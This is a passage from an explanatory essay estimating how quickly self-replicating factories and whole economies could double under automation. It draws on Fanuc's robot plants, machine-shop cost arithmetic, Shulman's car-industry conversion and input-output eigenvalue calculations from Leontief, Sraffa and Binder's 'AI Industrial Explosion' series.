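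Weight is also a poor guide to the amount of assembly work. The NASA appendix puts the average car part at about half a kilogram and assumes a tenth of a kilogram for the lunar factory, which gives a million parts. If fitting each part took one minute, a single robot arm would need almost two years of non-stop work. If the parts were ten times as heavy, the arm would finish in ten weeks, although the factory would weigh the same. Precision also adds work that weight doesn't reflect, because grinding a bearing to its final size takes machine time and removes almost no metal.

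Floors and buildings distort the measure in the opposite direction. The lunar factory would stand on a platform of melted rock 120 metres across, which is not counted in the 100 tonnes. If the platform were 10 centimetres thick, it would weigh about 3,400 tonnes. Five paving robots weighing 12 tonnes in total would lay it in one working year, the same time the rest of the factory would need to make 100 tonnes of machinery. Counting the platform as output would make the factory look 35 times as productive, even though it would replicate no faster.

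One remedy is to compare the steel in a plant with steel output, its concrete with concrete output, and its motors with motor output. For robots, machine tools and computers, a count of machines or their monetary value is usually more informative than mass, because equal weights can take very different amounts of work to make.

### Where weight is the better measure

Weight works best for materials that industry uses in bulk, such as steel and cement. It also suits transport, since trucks, ships and rockets have weight limits. If a 100-tonne factory imports 5 per cent of its weight for each copy, the first copy needs 5 tonnes of freight. After ten doublings there are about 1,000 factories, and copying them all requires about 5,000 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues found that launches from Earth would grow exponentially like this unless lunar industry made its own chips.

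The mass of a factory's output can also be used to check whether the design supplies enough energy. NASA's lunar factory has a nominal 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tonnes in a working year, or about 540 megajoules per kilogram. Metzger's first set uses 64 kilowatts to make 4 kilograms of parts an hour, or 58 megajoules per kilogram. That is less than the 80 megajoules per kilogram Shubov gives just for smelting aluminium. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight would supply some of the heat, and iron takes less energy than aluminium, but the power budget still looks tight. However, Metzger's model includes building far more solar cells than the equipment is expected to need, so later generations could use several times as much energy per kilogram.

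## Factories that build the machines they run on

At a few plants in Japan, robots assemble robots, and some machine-tool builders cut lathe parts on lathes they built themselves. If such a plant uses N machines of one type and builds Q of them a year, its self-production time by count is N/Q years. For a plant that uses 100 robots and builds 1,200 a year, that is one month.

But few plants make the whole machine. Suppose a plant adds a share h of each robot's value and buys the rest as parts. If its suppliers need as many robots per dollar of work as it does, the time for the whole robot is N/(h × Q). If h is a quarter, an estimate of one month becomes four months.

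The plant also uses machine tools, conveyors and a building. If robots make up a share m of the value of everything it uses, replacing all of it takes N/(m × h × Q). If m is one fifth, a replacement time of four months becomes 20 months. This time equals the plant's capital divided by its value added, so counting all the machines gives the same ratio as the estimate in money.

Leaving out h and m can give absurd results. Freitas and Merkle mention a fully automated IBM keyboard factory in Texas that is arguably partly self-replicating, because the computers that run it have keyboards. If the factory used 100 keyboards and made a million a year, its self-production time by count would be under an hour.

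### Fanuc's robot plants

The best-known case is a plant that Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, opened near Mount Fuji in January 1981. According to Freitas and Merkle, it cost $38 million and had a staff of 100, and Fanuc forecast that its first-year output of robots and other electronic goods would be worth about $70 million. At that rate, the payback time is 6.5 months. If the output were continuously reinvested and nothing wore out, the doubling time would be 4.5 months.

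Those figures use gross output. If the plant's value added were two-fifths of its sales, as is typical for US manufacturers, it would be $28 million. The payback time would then be 16 months and the doubling time about 11 months, or 13 with 9 per cent wear.

Counting robots gives a much shorter time. *Brother Robot*, a May 1981 newspaper article by Cooper, reported that the plant used 30 robots and made 350 a month. At that rate, it would have built another 30 in under three days. The output figure is doubtful. Even if the whole $70 million came from robots, 4,200 a year would mean less than $17,000 each, which was very cheap for an industrial robot at the time. In 1983, The Christian Science Monitor reported that Fanuc was about to double its output to around 185 robots a month, which implies that it had been making about 92. At that rate, building 30 robots would take about ten days.

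Both ten days and 6.5 months can be right for the same plant. With output of 92 robots a month and $70 million a year, each robot was worth at most $63,000. Thirty robots, which take ten days to make, come to $1.9 million at that price, or 5 per cent of what the plant cost. At the same rate, producing output worth as much as the whole plant takes 200 days, or about 6.5 months. The other 95 per cent of the cost went on equipment and buildings, which the ten-day figure doesn't include.

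The $70 million figure was also only a forecast. Fanuc expected sales to reach $300 million within five years, but Freitas and Merkle cite an account in which the plant failed economically and eventually shut down. Fanuc revived the idea in 1998 with a plant where a two-armed robot, guided by a vision sensor and six force sensors, assembles smaller robots from finished parts. Yaskawa, another Japanese maker, has used robots to build robots since 1990 and describes its plant as the first in the world to do so, although Fanuc's opened nine years earlier.

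Fanuc now builds about a hundred times as many robots as it did in 1983, though it has often built far fewer than it could. *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (Robotics & Automation News, 2017) reported that a new factory would raise capacity from 6,000 to 11,000 robots a month in August 2018. Fanuc built its 750,000th robot in July 2021 (*FANUC produces 750,000th industrial robot*, Manufacturing AUTOMATION, 2021), having averaged 5,800 a month since the 500,000th, slightly less than the old capacity. It took 26 months to build the next 250,000 and reach one million, an average of about 9,400 a month (*Major milestone*, Manufacturing AUTOMATION, 2023).

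Fanuc has "thousands" of robots working in its own plants, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot*. If there are between 2,000 and 5,000, Fanuc builds that many in 6 to 16 days. The time is even shorter if we count only the robots that help build robots, since some of them make controllers and machine tools instead.

The company's accounts suggest a far longer time. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) lists capital investment of ¥722 billion over the ten years to March 2025 and sales of ¥797 billion in the last of those years. If ten years of investment roughly equals the cost of replacing its plants, the payback time measured by gross output is 11 months. Operating profit and depreciation together came to ¥205 billion. Adding staff costs, assumed to average ¥10 million for each of the 10,113 employees, gives value added of about ¥306 billion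 and a payback time of 2.4 years. After allowing for 9 per cent wear, the doubling time is about two years, close to the estimate for US manufacturing as a whole.

This figure is rough because it includes service offices and covers a year when Fanuc was probably not working at full capacity. But it shows that a company can take only a week or two to build as many robots as it uses and still need years to earn back its capital.

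Fanuc makes an unusually large share of its robots' parts itself. It produces its own servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move a robot's joints, along with their amplifiers and controllers. In its motor-parts factory, robots load lathes and grinders that machine shafts and flanges, and the process is automatic from the supply of material to shipping. Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a sheet-metal factory where robots have cut, bent, welded and painted cabinets for robot controllers since 2000. But Fanuc still buys parts from outside suppliers and keeps stocks in case deliveries fail.

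### Machine tools, printers and humanoids

Machine tools come closer than robots to making their own parts, because much of a lathe or milling machine is metal cut by other lathes and milling machines. Freitas and Merkle report that Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese machine tool builder, uses its automated machining systems to make components for the machines in those systems. Haas Automation in California built over 600 computer-controlled machine tools in October 2000. If its machine shop ran 200 similar machines, Haas built that many in about ten days.

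Haas's machine shop ran two shifts, the second almost without people, but assembly, which still needed people, ran only one. Metal cutting was already easy to automate. *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a 1981 newspaper report, describes similarly automated machining at a Yamazaki plant. Twelve people ran the plant over two shifts, and it worked unattended through the night. A conventional plant would have needed 250 workers on every shift. Yamazaki offered to supply such a factory for about $20 million.

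Freitas and Merkle also describe a $3.2 million assembly plant, offered by the company SciNet, for producing "mini-plants", which are production lines built into 40-foot containers. There were over 700 types, for products including nails, ball bearings and machine tools. The stated capacity was 1,872 mini-plants a year, or seven or eight every working day, which is a lot for 3,060 square metres of floor. Freitas and Merkle think the range is wide enough that the plant could plausibly make a second assembly plant, but they found no evidence either way.

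With 3D printers, the share of value bought from suppliers matters most. Prusa Research, a Czech manufacturer, prints plastic parts for its printers on several hundred of its own machines. If one printer's plastic parts take 40 hours to print and each machine is busy 80 per cent of the time, a machine prints a full set about every two days. If those parts make up a tenth of the printer's value (h = 0.1), dividing by h raises the time to about three weeks. Plastic printers can't make the motors, steel rods and circuit boards, so even three weeks assumes that other factories can make them as quickly.

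Humanoid robots have the least evidence so far. In March 2025, the Californian company Figure announced a plant called BotQ, whose first line was designed to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, with Figure's own robots helping to build them. If 1,000 of its robots worked there, the plant at full output would take a month to build another 1,000. But 12,000 a year is a design capacity, equal to three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of all humanoid makers' output in 2025. Even an experienced maker can run for years at about half its planned capacity, as Fanuc did. The time a humanoid plant takes to build as many robots as it uses also means little until the robots do a known share of the work, since a plant with ten robots and 1,000 human workers would seem to reproduce itself almost at once.

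### How long a machine shop takes to build another

A machine shop can make most of the parts of its own tools, given steel and a skilled machinist. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman estimates how long a machinist would need to build a second shop. The method starts with the price of all the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel in them, and treats everything left as pay for labour. The time in years is

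T = (P − c × W) / (w × H),

where P is the price of the machines, W their weight, c the price of steel per kilogram, w the machinist's hourly pay and H the hours worked in a year.

Feynman estimates about a year but does not list the prices and weights behind that figure. A professional machinist gave a similar answer, which Feynman calls weak evidence that the estimate is not far off.

The method can be tried on a real price list. Open Source Ecology's *Basic Workshop Cost*, from a project that designs machinery for people to build themselves, lists seven tools:

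| Tool | Price |
|---|---|
| Computer-controlled torch table | $12,000 |
| Ironworker, for shearing and punching steel | $21,000 |
| Milling machine, used | $17,000 |
| Lathe, used | $15,000 |
| Heavy drill press | $10,000 |
| Welder | $2,000 |
| Acetylene torch | $400 |
| Total | $77,400 |

Feynman's essay describes a one-fifth-scale shop weighing about 50 kilograms. A full-size version would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as heavy, or 6,250 kilograms. At $2 a kilogram, the steel would cost $12,500, leaving $64,900 for labour. At $30 an hour, that pays for about 2,160 hours of work, or 1.1 years at 2,000 hours a year.

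Open Source Ecology says people can build the same tools themselves for $14,100, although its separate figures add up to about $12,600. Subtracting $14,100 instead of the cost of steel still gives 1.1 years. Materials are such a small part of the price that an error in their cost hardly changes the result.

The result depends much more on prices and wages. The mill and lathe on the list are second-hand. If new ones cost twice as much, using them raises the time to 1.6 years. If the machinist's time costs $50 an hour instead of $30, the time falls to eight months.

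Feynman points out that the method overestimates the labour, because the price of a machine also covers transport, marketing and profit. Other errors make the estimate too low. Companies that build machine tools save many hours by using foundries and large grinders, and a machinist with seven general-purpose tools would work more slowly. Feynman allows for this too, and includes equipment for winding motors and making ball bearings.

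Part of the price also pays for work that no machine shop can do. Feynman estimates that the shop's inputs are 92 per cent steel and 6 per cent lubricants by weight. The other 2 per cent, which includes copper wire, grinding wheels and electronics, makes up a much larger share of the cost. If motors and controls bought from other factories account for a quarter of the price on the list, the machinist needs about nine months to make the rest.

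The one-year figure is for a single worker, who can't keep all the tools busy. If three machinists could share them without waiting for one another, they would finish in about four months. Feynman argues that robots working non-stop with miniature tools would need five weeks.

### Converting the car industry to robots

Car manufacturing is the largest machine-building industry that might switch to making robots. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argues this in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Each year, robot makers produce hundreds of thousands of industrial robots and take in tens of billions of dollars, while carmakers produce over 60 million cars and take in more than $2 trillion. Shulman says car factories could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same mass of robots as they now do of cars.

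The arithmetic on mass is right. Sixty million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots.

Judged by cost, the same industry would make far fewer robots. Shulman puts the price of a good industrial robot at about $50,000, so $2 trillion would buy 40 million. Shulman expects mass production and cheap AI labour to cut the cost tenfold or more, and at $5,000 each the same money would buy 400 million. Reaching a billion would require a price of $2,000, a 25-fold cut.

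Parts are a bigger problem than mass. If a humanoid has 30 motorised joints, building a billion humanoids a year takes 30 billion motors, most with precise gears and sensors. If a car has 40 small electric motors, the car industry uses about 2.4 billion a year, and most of those only move windows, seats and pumps. Body presses and engine lines would need new tooling or have no use. Shulman considers hands the scarcest part, since manufacturers make few of them, partly because the software to control them doesn't yet exist.

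People would do the physical work at first. Shulman imagines AI systems directing workers through headsets, so that someone with no training could do skilled assembly. Office workers could move to physical jobs, and factory workers would spend less time deciding what to do next. With this help, the robot industry might grow to ten times the size of today's car industry and make 10 billion robots a year. Shulman expects that in less than a year the robots would be able to do more physical work than humans. They would then build more factories and robots without human labor.

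Shulman estimates how fast the robots could then double by starting with how long a robot takes to earn back its price. If a $50,000 robot does work worth $250,000 a year, it pays for itself in 2.4 months. But today's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over about ten years of production. In a system that doubles every year, most factories are new, and Shulman says the factory cost per robot would rise about tenfold. He expects savings from scale and cheap AI labour to offset this, so he estimates a doubling time of months.

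Forethought makes the same correction in its humanoid estimate, where a $100,000 robot does $240,000 worth of work a year and would naively pay for itself in five months. The size of the correction depends on how much of the robot's price goes on factories. If C is the price, V the value of a year's work and s the share of the price that pays for factories over ten years, the payback time T satisfies

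T = (C/V) × [(1 − s) + s × 10/T].

The table gives the solutions in months.

| Share of price spent on factories | $100,000 robot, $240,000 a year | $50,000 robot, $250,000 a year | $5,000 robot, $250,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 per cent | 13 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 50 per cent | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| 100 per cent | 24 | 17 | 5 |

With continuous reinvestment, the doubling times are 0.69 times as long, so the first robot's doubling time is 9 to 17 months in the cases that include factories. Forethought's figure of one to two years, which doesn't yet allow for cheaper labour, fits the first column. Shulman's doubling within months is easy to reach if robots cost $5,000, but harder at today's prices.

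The value of a robot's work is just as uncertain. These figures assume that it stays equal to what skilled human labour earns now, although billions of robots would push wages down. A later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, suggests that a few months could be a conservative estimate of the time needed to copy the whole machine economy. That estimate is based on how fast living things reproduce, so it is evidence about what future technology might do rather than about car factories.

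### Parts from slower plants

A robot plant can double its output only if it can get twice as many parts. A typical industrial robot has six joints, each with a motor, a gear reducer and bearings. To make 9,400 robots a month, Fanuc needs about 56,000 sets of these parts. To double that supply, gear makers need more grinding machines, foundries need more furnaces, and chip plants need more of some of the most expensive equipment in industry. The extra factories also need buildings and electricity, which no robot plant produces.

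Existing suppliers can delay the effect of this limit. Suppose robot makers use 1 per cent of the world's bearings and could double their output every month if parts were unlimited, while bearing makers need two years to double theirs. By outbidding other buyers, robot makers could double their output six times in six months, when they would be using more than half of all bearings. They would run out before completing the next doubling. After that, robot output could grow no faster than bearing output unless designers found a way to use fewer bearings per robot.

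A car industry converted to making humanoid robots would reach this limit much sooner, because making a billion a year would require about 12 times as many motors as carmakers use today.

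## Counting the whole supply chain

An example with two sectors shows how to work out the fastest rate at which a factory and its suppliers can grow together.

Suppose a machine shop needs 0.2 machine-years of capital for each machine it builds, so a shop with 200 machines builds 1,000 a year. If it kept them all, its stock would grow at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5 per year and double in about seven weeks.

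Each machine also needs one unit of material, say a set of castings. A foundry that runs on the same type of machine ties up 0.5 machine-years to produce each set. Building 1,000 machines a year then takes 200 machines in the shop and 500 in the foundry. Those 700 machines add 1,000 to the stock in a year, so the growth rate is

1/(0.2 + 0.5) = 1.43 a year,

and the stock doubles in about six months.

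This rate requires the right division of machines between the foundry and the shop. If the 700 machines were split evenly, the foundry could supply castings for only 700 new machines a year, and the shop would be idle 60 per cent of the time. Growth would start at 1 a year and reach 1.43 only after the foundry had received enough of the new machines.

Growth also depends more on the foundry's capital needs than on the shop's. Halving the capital the shop needs raises growth from 1.43 to 1.67 a year, while halving the capital the foundry needs raises it to 2.22.

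Suppliers use their own products too. If the foundry uses up 0.2 sets of castings for every set it makes, it has to produce 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25 sets for each set that reaches the shop. This takes 0.625 machine-years instead of 0.5 and cuts growth to 1.21 a year. If a tenth of all machines also wear out each year, growth falls to 1.11 and the doubling time rises to seven and a half months.

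### From two sectors to a national table

A real economy has hundreds of such loops. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to track them. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

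The calculation uses these quantities:

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output.
- A is the table of materials and services. Each entry is the amount of one good that an industry uses up per unit of its own output, such as the steel in a car.
- B is the table of capital. Each entry is the amount of one good that an industry must hold as equipment or buildings per unit of yearly output.
- D is the table of replacements. Each entry is the amount of one good that an industry needs each year to replace worn-out capital, again per unit of output.
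- g is the growth rate, the same for every industry.

If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, industry either uses up its output as materials, replaces worn-out capital with it, or adds it to the capital stock:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The last term comes from the rule that capital must grow in step with output. Watkins, in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*, writes this rule as K = BX, where K is the stock of each capital good and X is output. Any increase in X therefore requires B times that increase in new capital.

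Rearranging the equation gives

Mx = (1/g)x, where M = (I − A − D)⁻¹B.

Here I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse, marked by ⁻¹, adds up the output needed from suppliers, their suppliers and so on, as the sum 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... did for the foundry. Each entry of M is the total output needed from one industry to build and maintain the capital that another industry uses to produce one unit of output per year.

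Multiplying by M changes the proportions of most mixes of output, but for a few mixes it multiplies every output by the same number, called an eigenvalue. When every industry depends on every other, directly or through suppliers, only the largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix in which all outputs are positive. As noted earlier, that eigenvalue is the economy's payback time, and 1 divided by it is the maximum growth rate. In the first version of the example, both rows of M are (0.2, 0.5), so the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0. The maximum growth rate is 1/0.7, or 1.43 a year, as before.

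The mathematician John von Neumann had published a more general version in 1937, in which several methods can make the same good and one method can make several goods at once. Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966), in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, explain how it handles wear. A year-old machine counts as a different good from a new one, so a process can take in a new lathe and turn out a used lathe along with its product.

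They also warn about "rabbit rates". If an economy contains something that needs only itself to multiply, such as rabbits, and it multiplies faster than everything else, then the economy's maximum growth rate is the rabbits' rate, even if the planner wants to produce steel. Szyld (1985), in *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution*, found that balanced growth is possible if each sector depends on all the others for either materials or capital. It can also be possible in other cases, depending on how fast groups of sectors would grow if cut off from the rest.

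Economists call the long-run tendency towards this rate the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip may save time by detouring to a motorway. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* derives one version of it, and *Application of a turnpike theorem to planning for efficient accumulation* (1968) uses Japan as its example.

### The US estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied the calculation to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. The paper uses the BEA's detailed tables for 2017, the most recent available, and covers 398 industries.

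The entries in A come directly from the national accounts. If carmakers spend $5 on steel for every $100 of cars, the entry is 0.05. BEA publishes no such table for capital, so to build B, Binder first divides the value of each industry's equipment and structures by its output. Binder then splits that capital among about 60 types of asset, such as trucks, metalworking machinery and warehouses, and matches each type to the industry that makes it. If an industry holds 80 cents of capital per dollar of output and a tenth of that is trucks, each dollar of output needs 8 cents' worth of trucks. D uses the same breakdown, with separate depreciation rates for equipment and structures.

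The public infrastructure consists of $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewer systems, and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned power utilities. Industries that spend more on transport, for example, are assigned a larger share of the roads.

If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the maximum balanced growth rate would be 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Longer working hours would raise the rate, and the cost of robots and computers would lower it slightly.

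The doubling time matches the earlier estimate for US manufacturing without intellectual property, which *Part 1* also leaves out. The match is partly luck, because using the full table has two opposing effects. Including power stations and roads slows the estimated growth, but allowing the economy to concentrate on the industries that help it grow speeds it up.

That concentration greatly changes the economy. The table lists the largest industries in the fastest-growing mix, after accounting for the cost of robots and computers.

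| Industry | Share of output today, per cent | Share at maximum growth, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| Machinery | 1.1 | 17.1 |
| Primary metals | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4 |
| Data centres | – | 0.5 |

The first six industries' share of output rises from about 10 per cent to 62 per cent. The shares are measured at today's prices, which would change as the economy shifted, so *Part 1* puts more weight on how many times larger each industry's share becomes. Machinery's share grows about sixteenfold and primary metals' about elevenfold. The mix also shows that 0.61 is not a rabbit rate, because it comes from heavy industries that buy from one another.

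The figure is only a maximum, not a prediction that anyone will try to grow so fast. Similarly, the analyses in the series show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", according to a comment posted with a copy of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview in which Binder discusses the series.

### The same calculation for other countries

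If American industry happened to use unusually little capital, the US figure would be a poor guide to industry elsewhere. *Part 1* therefore repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using data for 2018. These tables have only 45 sectors. Some of the results are:

| Country | Maximum growth rate a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 |
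| Italy | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom (excluded) | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Ireland (excluded) | 1.14 | 0.6 |

Binder excludes Ireland because of its multinationals' profits, and the United Kingdom because of a problem in its capital data. The mean for the other 16 countries is 0.54 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years.

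The check makes it unlikely that the US result is peculiar to American industry. But it can't reveal errors in the formula's assumptions, because it uses the same formula. Some of the gap between Germany and France may come from how long their statisticians assume machines last, because assuming longer lives makes a country appear to own more capital and grow more slowly.

The US rate is 0.54 when calculated with 45 sectors and 0.61 with 398. Binder attributes the gap to averaging, because a broad sector combines industries that need a lot of capital with others that need little. With finer tables, the typical country's rate might be closer to 0.6.

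### Why single industries look so much faster

Part 4 of Binder's series also gives self-production times for several industries other than machine shops. These times apply to the same modelled economy, in which robots do the work, plants run at emergency levels and industry has no offices or other capital that exists only for people. That economy grows at a rate of 1.15 a year, nearly twice the free-labour estimate.

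| Industry | Self-production time, years | Growth ceiling, a year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 9.0 | 28 days |
| Electric power generation | 0.082 | 12.3 | 21 days |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 12.6 | 20 days |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 19.1 | 13 days |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 20.1 | 13 days |
| Material handling equipment | 0.046 | 21.9 | 12 days |
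| Computing | 0.028 | 35.8 | 7 days |
| Whole economy | 0.87 | 1.15 | 220 days |

Each industry's time is on the diagonal of M, where the industry's row meets its own column. These times limit growth, because the economy's payback time must be at least as long as the longest of them. The proof is in an appendix to Part 4. No entry of M is negative, so reducing entries toward zero can never raise the largest eigenvalue. If every entry except one on the diagonal is set to zero, the largest eigenvalue equals that entry, so the largest eigenvalue of M must be at least as large.

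The ceilings are far above the actual rate because each counts only one industry's work. The machine shops' 19 days cover the machine-shop work that goes into new machine shops, but not the steel, electricity or buildings. In the two-sector example, the diagonal entries are 0.2 for the shop and 0.5 for the foundry, which give ceilings of 5 and 2 a year. The true payback time is their sum, 0.7 years.

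Adding up the diagonal gives the exact payback time in the example because the other eigenvalue is zero. In any table, the diagonal adds up to the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the total is close to the payback time if the other eigenvalues are small or cancel out. The seven industries listed add up to 0.45 years, about half the economy's 0.87, and hundreds of others could account for the rest.

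A test in Part 4 suggests adding the times works reasonably well for energy. When Binder makes all energy free, maximum growth rises from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the payback time by about 0.20 years. The times for oil and gas and for electric power add up to 0.19 years.

The addition is still only a rule of thumb. *A New Empirical Contribution To An Old Theoretical Puzzle* (2022) examined 307 US tables of materials, each covering 15 to 425 industries, and found that the smaller eigenvalues grew relative to the largest as the tables became more detailed. It also cites evidence that including fixed capital makes the eigenvalues drop off much faster after the first, which would make the addition more accurate.

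The ceilings also depend on how finely statisticians divide the economy. Suppose they split the foundry into five industries, each making a fifth of every set of castings. Each would tie up 0.1 machine-years per machine, so its ceiling would be 10 a year, but the whole system would still grow at 1.43 a year. A table of about 400 industries divides the economy so finely that almost every ceiling is far too high.

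A single industry's ceiling is most useful when that industry accounts for most of the whole economy's payback time. In the solar-powered version described earlier, power generation makes up about three-quarters of it.

### Sraffa's maximum rate of profit

Economists who study prices have long calculated nearly the same number for a different purpose. Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist at Cambridge, asked what rate of profit every industry would earn if wages were zero. Prices would then have to cover materials, replacements and a uniform profit on capital:

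p = p(A + D) + RpB,

where p is the list of prices and R is the maximum rate of profit. The growth equation uses the same tables, so R and g are equal. The reason is easy to see: if workers received nothing and owners reinvested all their profits, capital would grow at the rate of profit.

Ochoa (1989), in *Values, prices and wage-profit curves in the US economy*, calculated this rate from tables of 71 US industries between 1947 and 1972. R fell sharply from 1947 to 1958, rose until 1967, and fell again by 1972. Ochoa gives the values only in a chart covering five of the years. The chart's profit axis ends at 70 per cent, so R was no higher than about 0.7 a year and the doubling time was at least one year.

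This is useful support for Binder's estimate because Ochoa was testing theories of value, not studying automation. Ochoa also found that the mix of industries needed for balanced growth differed from the actual mix by an average of 386 per cent in 1967. That year, the actual rate of profit was 38 per cent of the maximum, and wages took 52 per cent of income after depreciation and indirect taxes. If owners had reinvested all their profit, capital could have grown about 2.6 times as fast with free labour as with paid labour.

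The two researchers disagree about the same period, though. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* calculates free-labour rates from older US tables and finds that the rate has more than halved since 1947. If it is now at least 0.61, it must have been above 1.2 in 1947, but Ochoa's rate for that year was at most about 0.7.

Differences in how they measure capital could explain much of the gap. Ochoa uses gross stocks, while Binder uses net stocks, which can be half as large, as noted for manufacturing. Doubling every entry in B while keeping yearly replacements the same would cut Binder's growth rate from 0.61 to about 0.31 a year and raise the doubling time from 1.1 to 2.3 years. Since old machines usually work less well than new ones, the best figure probably lies between these two times.

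Both sets of stocks also depend on assumed asset lives. Ochoa warns that the results are very sensitive to these assumptions and that the values in use are unreliable.

An older set of estimates also provides only apparent support. Hamburger and colleagues used tables of nine industries to calculate the factor by which the US economy could grow each period. The factors were 1.92 for 1919, 2.24 for 1929, 2.39 for 1939 and 2.22 for 1947. If each period is a year, the economy could double in about 10 to 13 months.

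But these tables don't include capital stocks. The only delay comes from assuming that materials bought in one period become products in the next. If that took a month instead of a year, the same tables would imply a doubling about once a month. Hamburger and colleagues themselves call the rates "unreasonably high" because the data leave out capital and labour needs.

### Fixed recipes and average plants

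Input-output calculations assume that each industry has only one production method, and that doubling its output takes exactly twice as much of every input. *Part 3* shows how cheap labour would change the best method by comparing a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. The older mill needs less capital per tonne of steel, so it would be the better choice if labour were nearly free. Decades of replacing workers with machines explain most of the fall in the US growth rate since 1947.

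In 1966, Hamburger and colleagues combined the tables for 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947 and selected the best recipe for each good. This raised the growth factor to 3.09, compared with 2.39 for the best single year. The fastest-growing combination used the mining, metalworking and fuel recipes from 1919 and the transport recipe from 1947. These factors still leave out capital, so only the direction of the change is informative.

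Combining recipes from different decades assumes that the products are interchangeable, so that a dollar's worth of 1939 bus is as useful to a 1947 transport company as a dollar's worth of 1947 bus. *Part 3* deals with this by treating each year's economy as an island that must use its own methods. A 1972 aluminium smelter, for example, has to rely on 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. The islands get robots and computers from 2017 and can trade only goods that are similar enough to compare, such as aluminium and electricity.

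In the most cautious version, which allows trade only in goods measured in physical units, the maximum growth rate rises from 0.88 to 1.12 a year. Both figures assume emergency levels of production, fast construction and no capital that serves only human workers. Holding recipes fixed therefore seems to make the estimate roughly a quarter too low in this comparison.

The tables also describe average plants, while growth depends on the next plant built. In the productivity data that *Part 3* uses, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 per cent more than an average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the spread by improving management, research, computing and skills. The rest reflects location, pricing and errors in the data. Binder also assumes that half of the improvement saves only labour, which matters little once labour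 is cheap, so the effect on growth is modest. This estimate is much more cautious than Forethought's assumption that better management could double or quadruple output.

Using net stocks has the opposite effect, because they understate what the next plant's machines would cost. If correcting for this raised the capital needed by half, it would outweigh Binder's entire gain from better management.

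### Scarce parts inside broad sectors

A table can't show a shortage within one of its sectors. Suppose the material in the two-sector example is half fasteners, which tie up 0.1 machine-years per unit, and half bearings, which tie up 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the table gives a growth rate of 1.43 a year. The true rate is 1/(0.2 + 0.9) = 0.91 if the machine shop needs only bearings, and 1/(0.2 + 0.1) = 3.33 if it needs only fasteners. The average is right only if the growing economy buys the same mix of products from the sector as today's customers do.

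This problem is worse for capital, because BEA reports capital stocks for only about 70 industries rather than 398. *Part 1* therefore gives each detailed industry the same capital per dollar of output as the broader group it belongs to. A maker of precision grinding machines may get the same ratio as a maker of farm equipment. Researchers have few alternatives. According to *A New Empirical Contribution To An Old Theoretical Puzzle*, there are no ready-made US capital tables in input-output form, and existing estimates cover 65 to 71 industries.

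A more detailed table would not necessarily give a higher growth rate. Hamburger and colleagues cite proofs that merging goods never lowers the calculated rate and merging production processes never raises it. Merging both, as a national table does, can change the rate in either direction. Going from 45 to 398 sectors raised the US rate, but that is only one comparison.

The smaller a sector is, the less an error in its capital figure changes the estimated growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.61 a year, the payback time is about 1.64 years. If a sector accounts for 0.01 years of that but really needs ten times the capital listed in the table, the payback time rises by 0.09 years and the growth rate falls to 0.58. If the sector accounts for 0.1 years, the same error cuts the growth rate to 0.39.

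Computer chips are the obvious candidate for such an error. They make up about half the value of data-centre capital in *Part 1*, but data centres produce only 0.5 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix, so moderate errors in the cost of chips would have little effect. However, the table doesn't separate the most advanced chips from simpler ones, or show that a single company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones. If automated factories could run only on advanced chips, the table could omit a serious limit on growth.

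### Growing without foreign trade

The calculation also assumes a closed economy. American factories use many imported parts, but the table treats these as if American industries made them with American amounts of capital. If a foreign chip plant needs twice as much capital as the US average for electronics, the estimate leaves out the extra capital.

Trade could let one country grow much faster than the closed-economy rate. Suppose the machine shop trades a tenth of a machine for each set of castings from abroad. It no longer needs a foundry, so it grows at (1 − 0.1)/0.2 = 4.5 a year instead of 1.43 and doubles its stock of machines in eight weeks. This can last only while the shop is a small customer, as with robot makers and their bearings.

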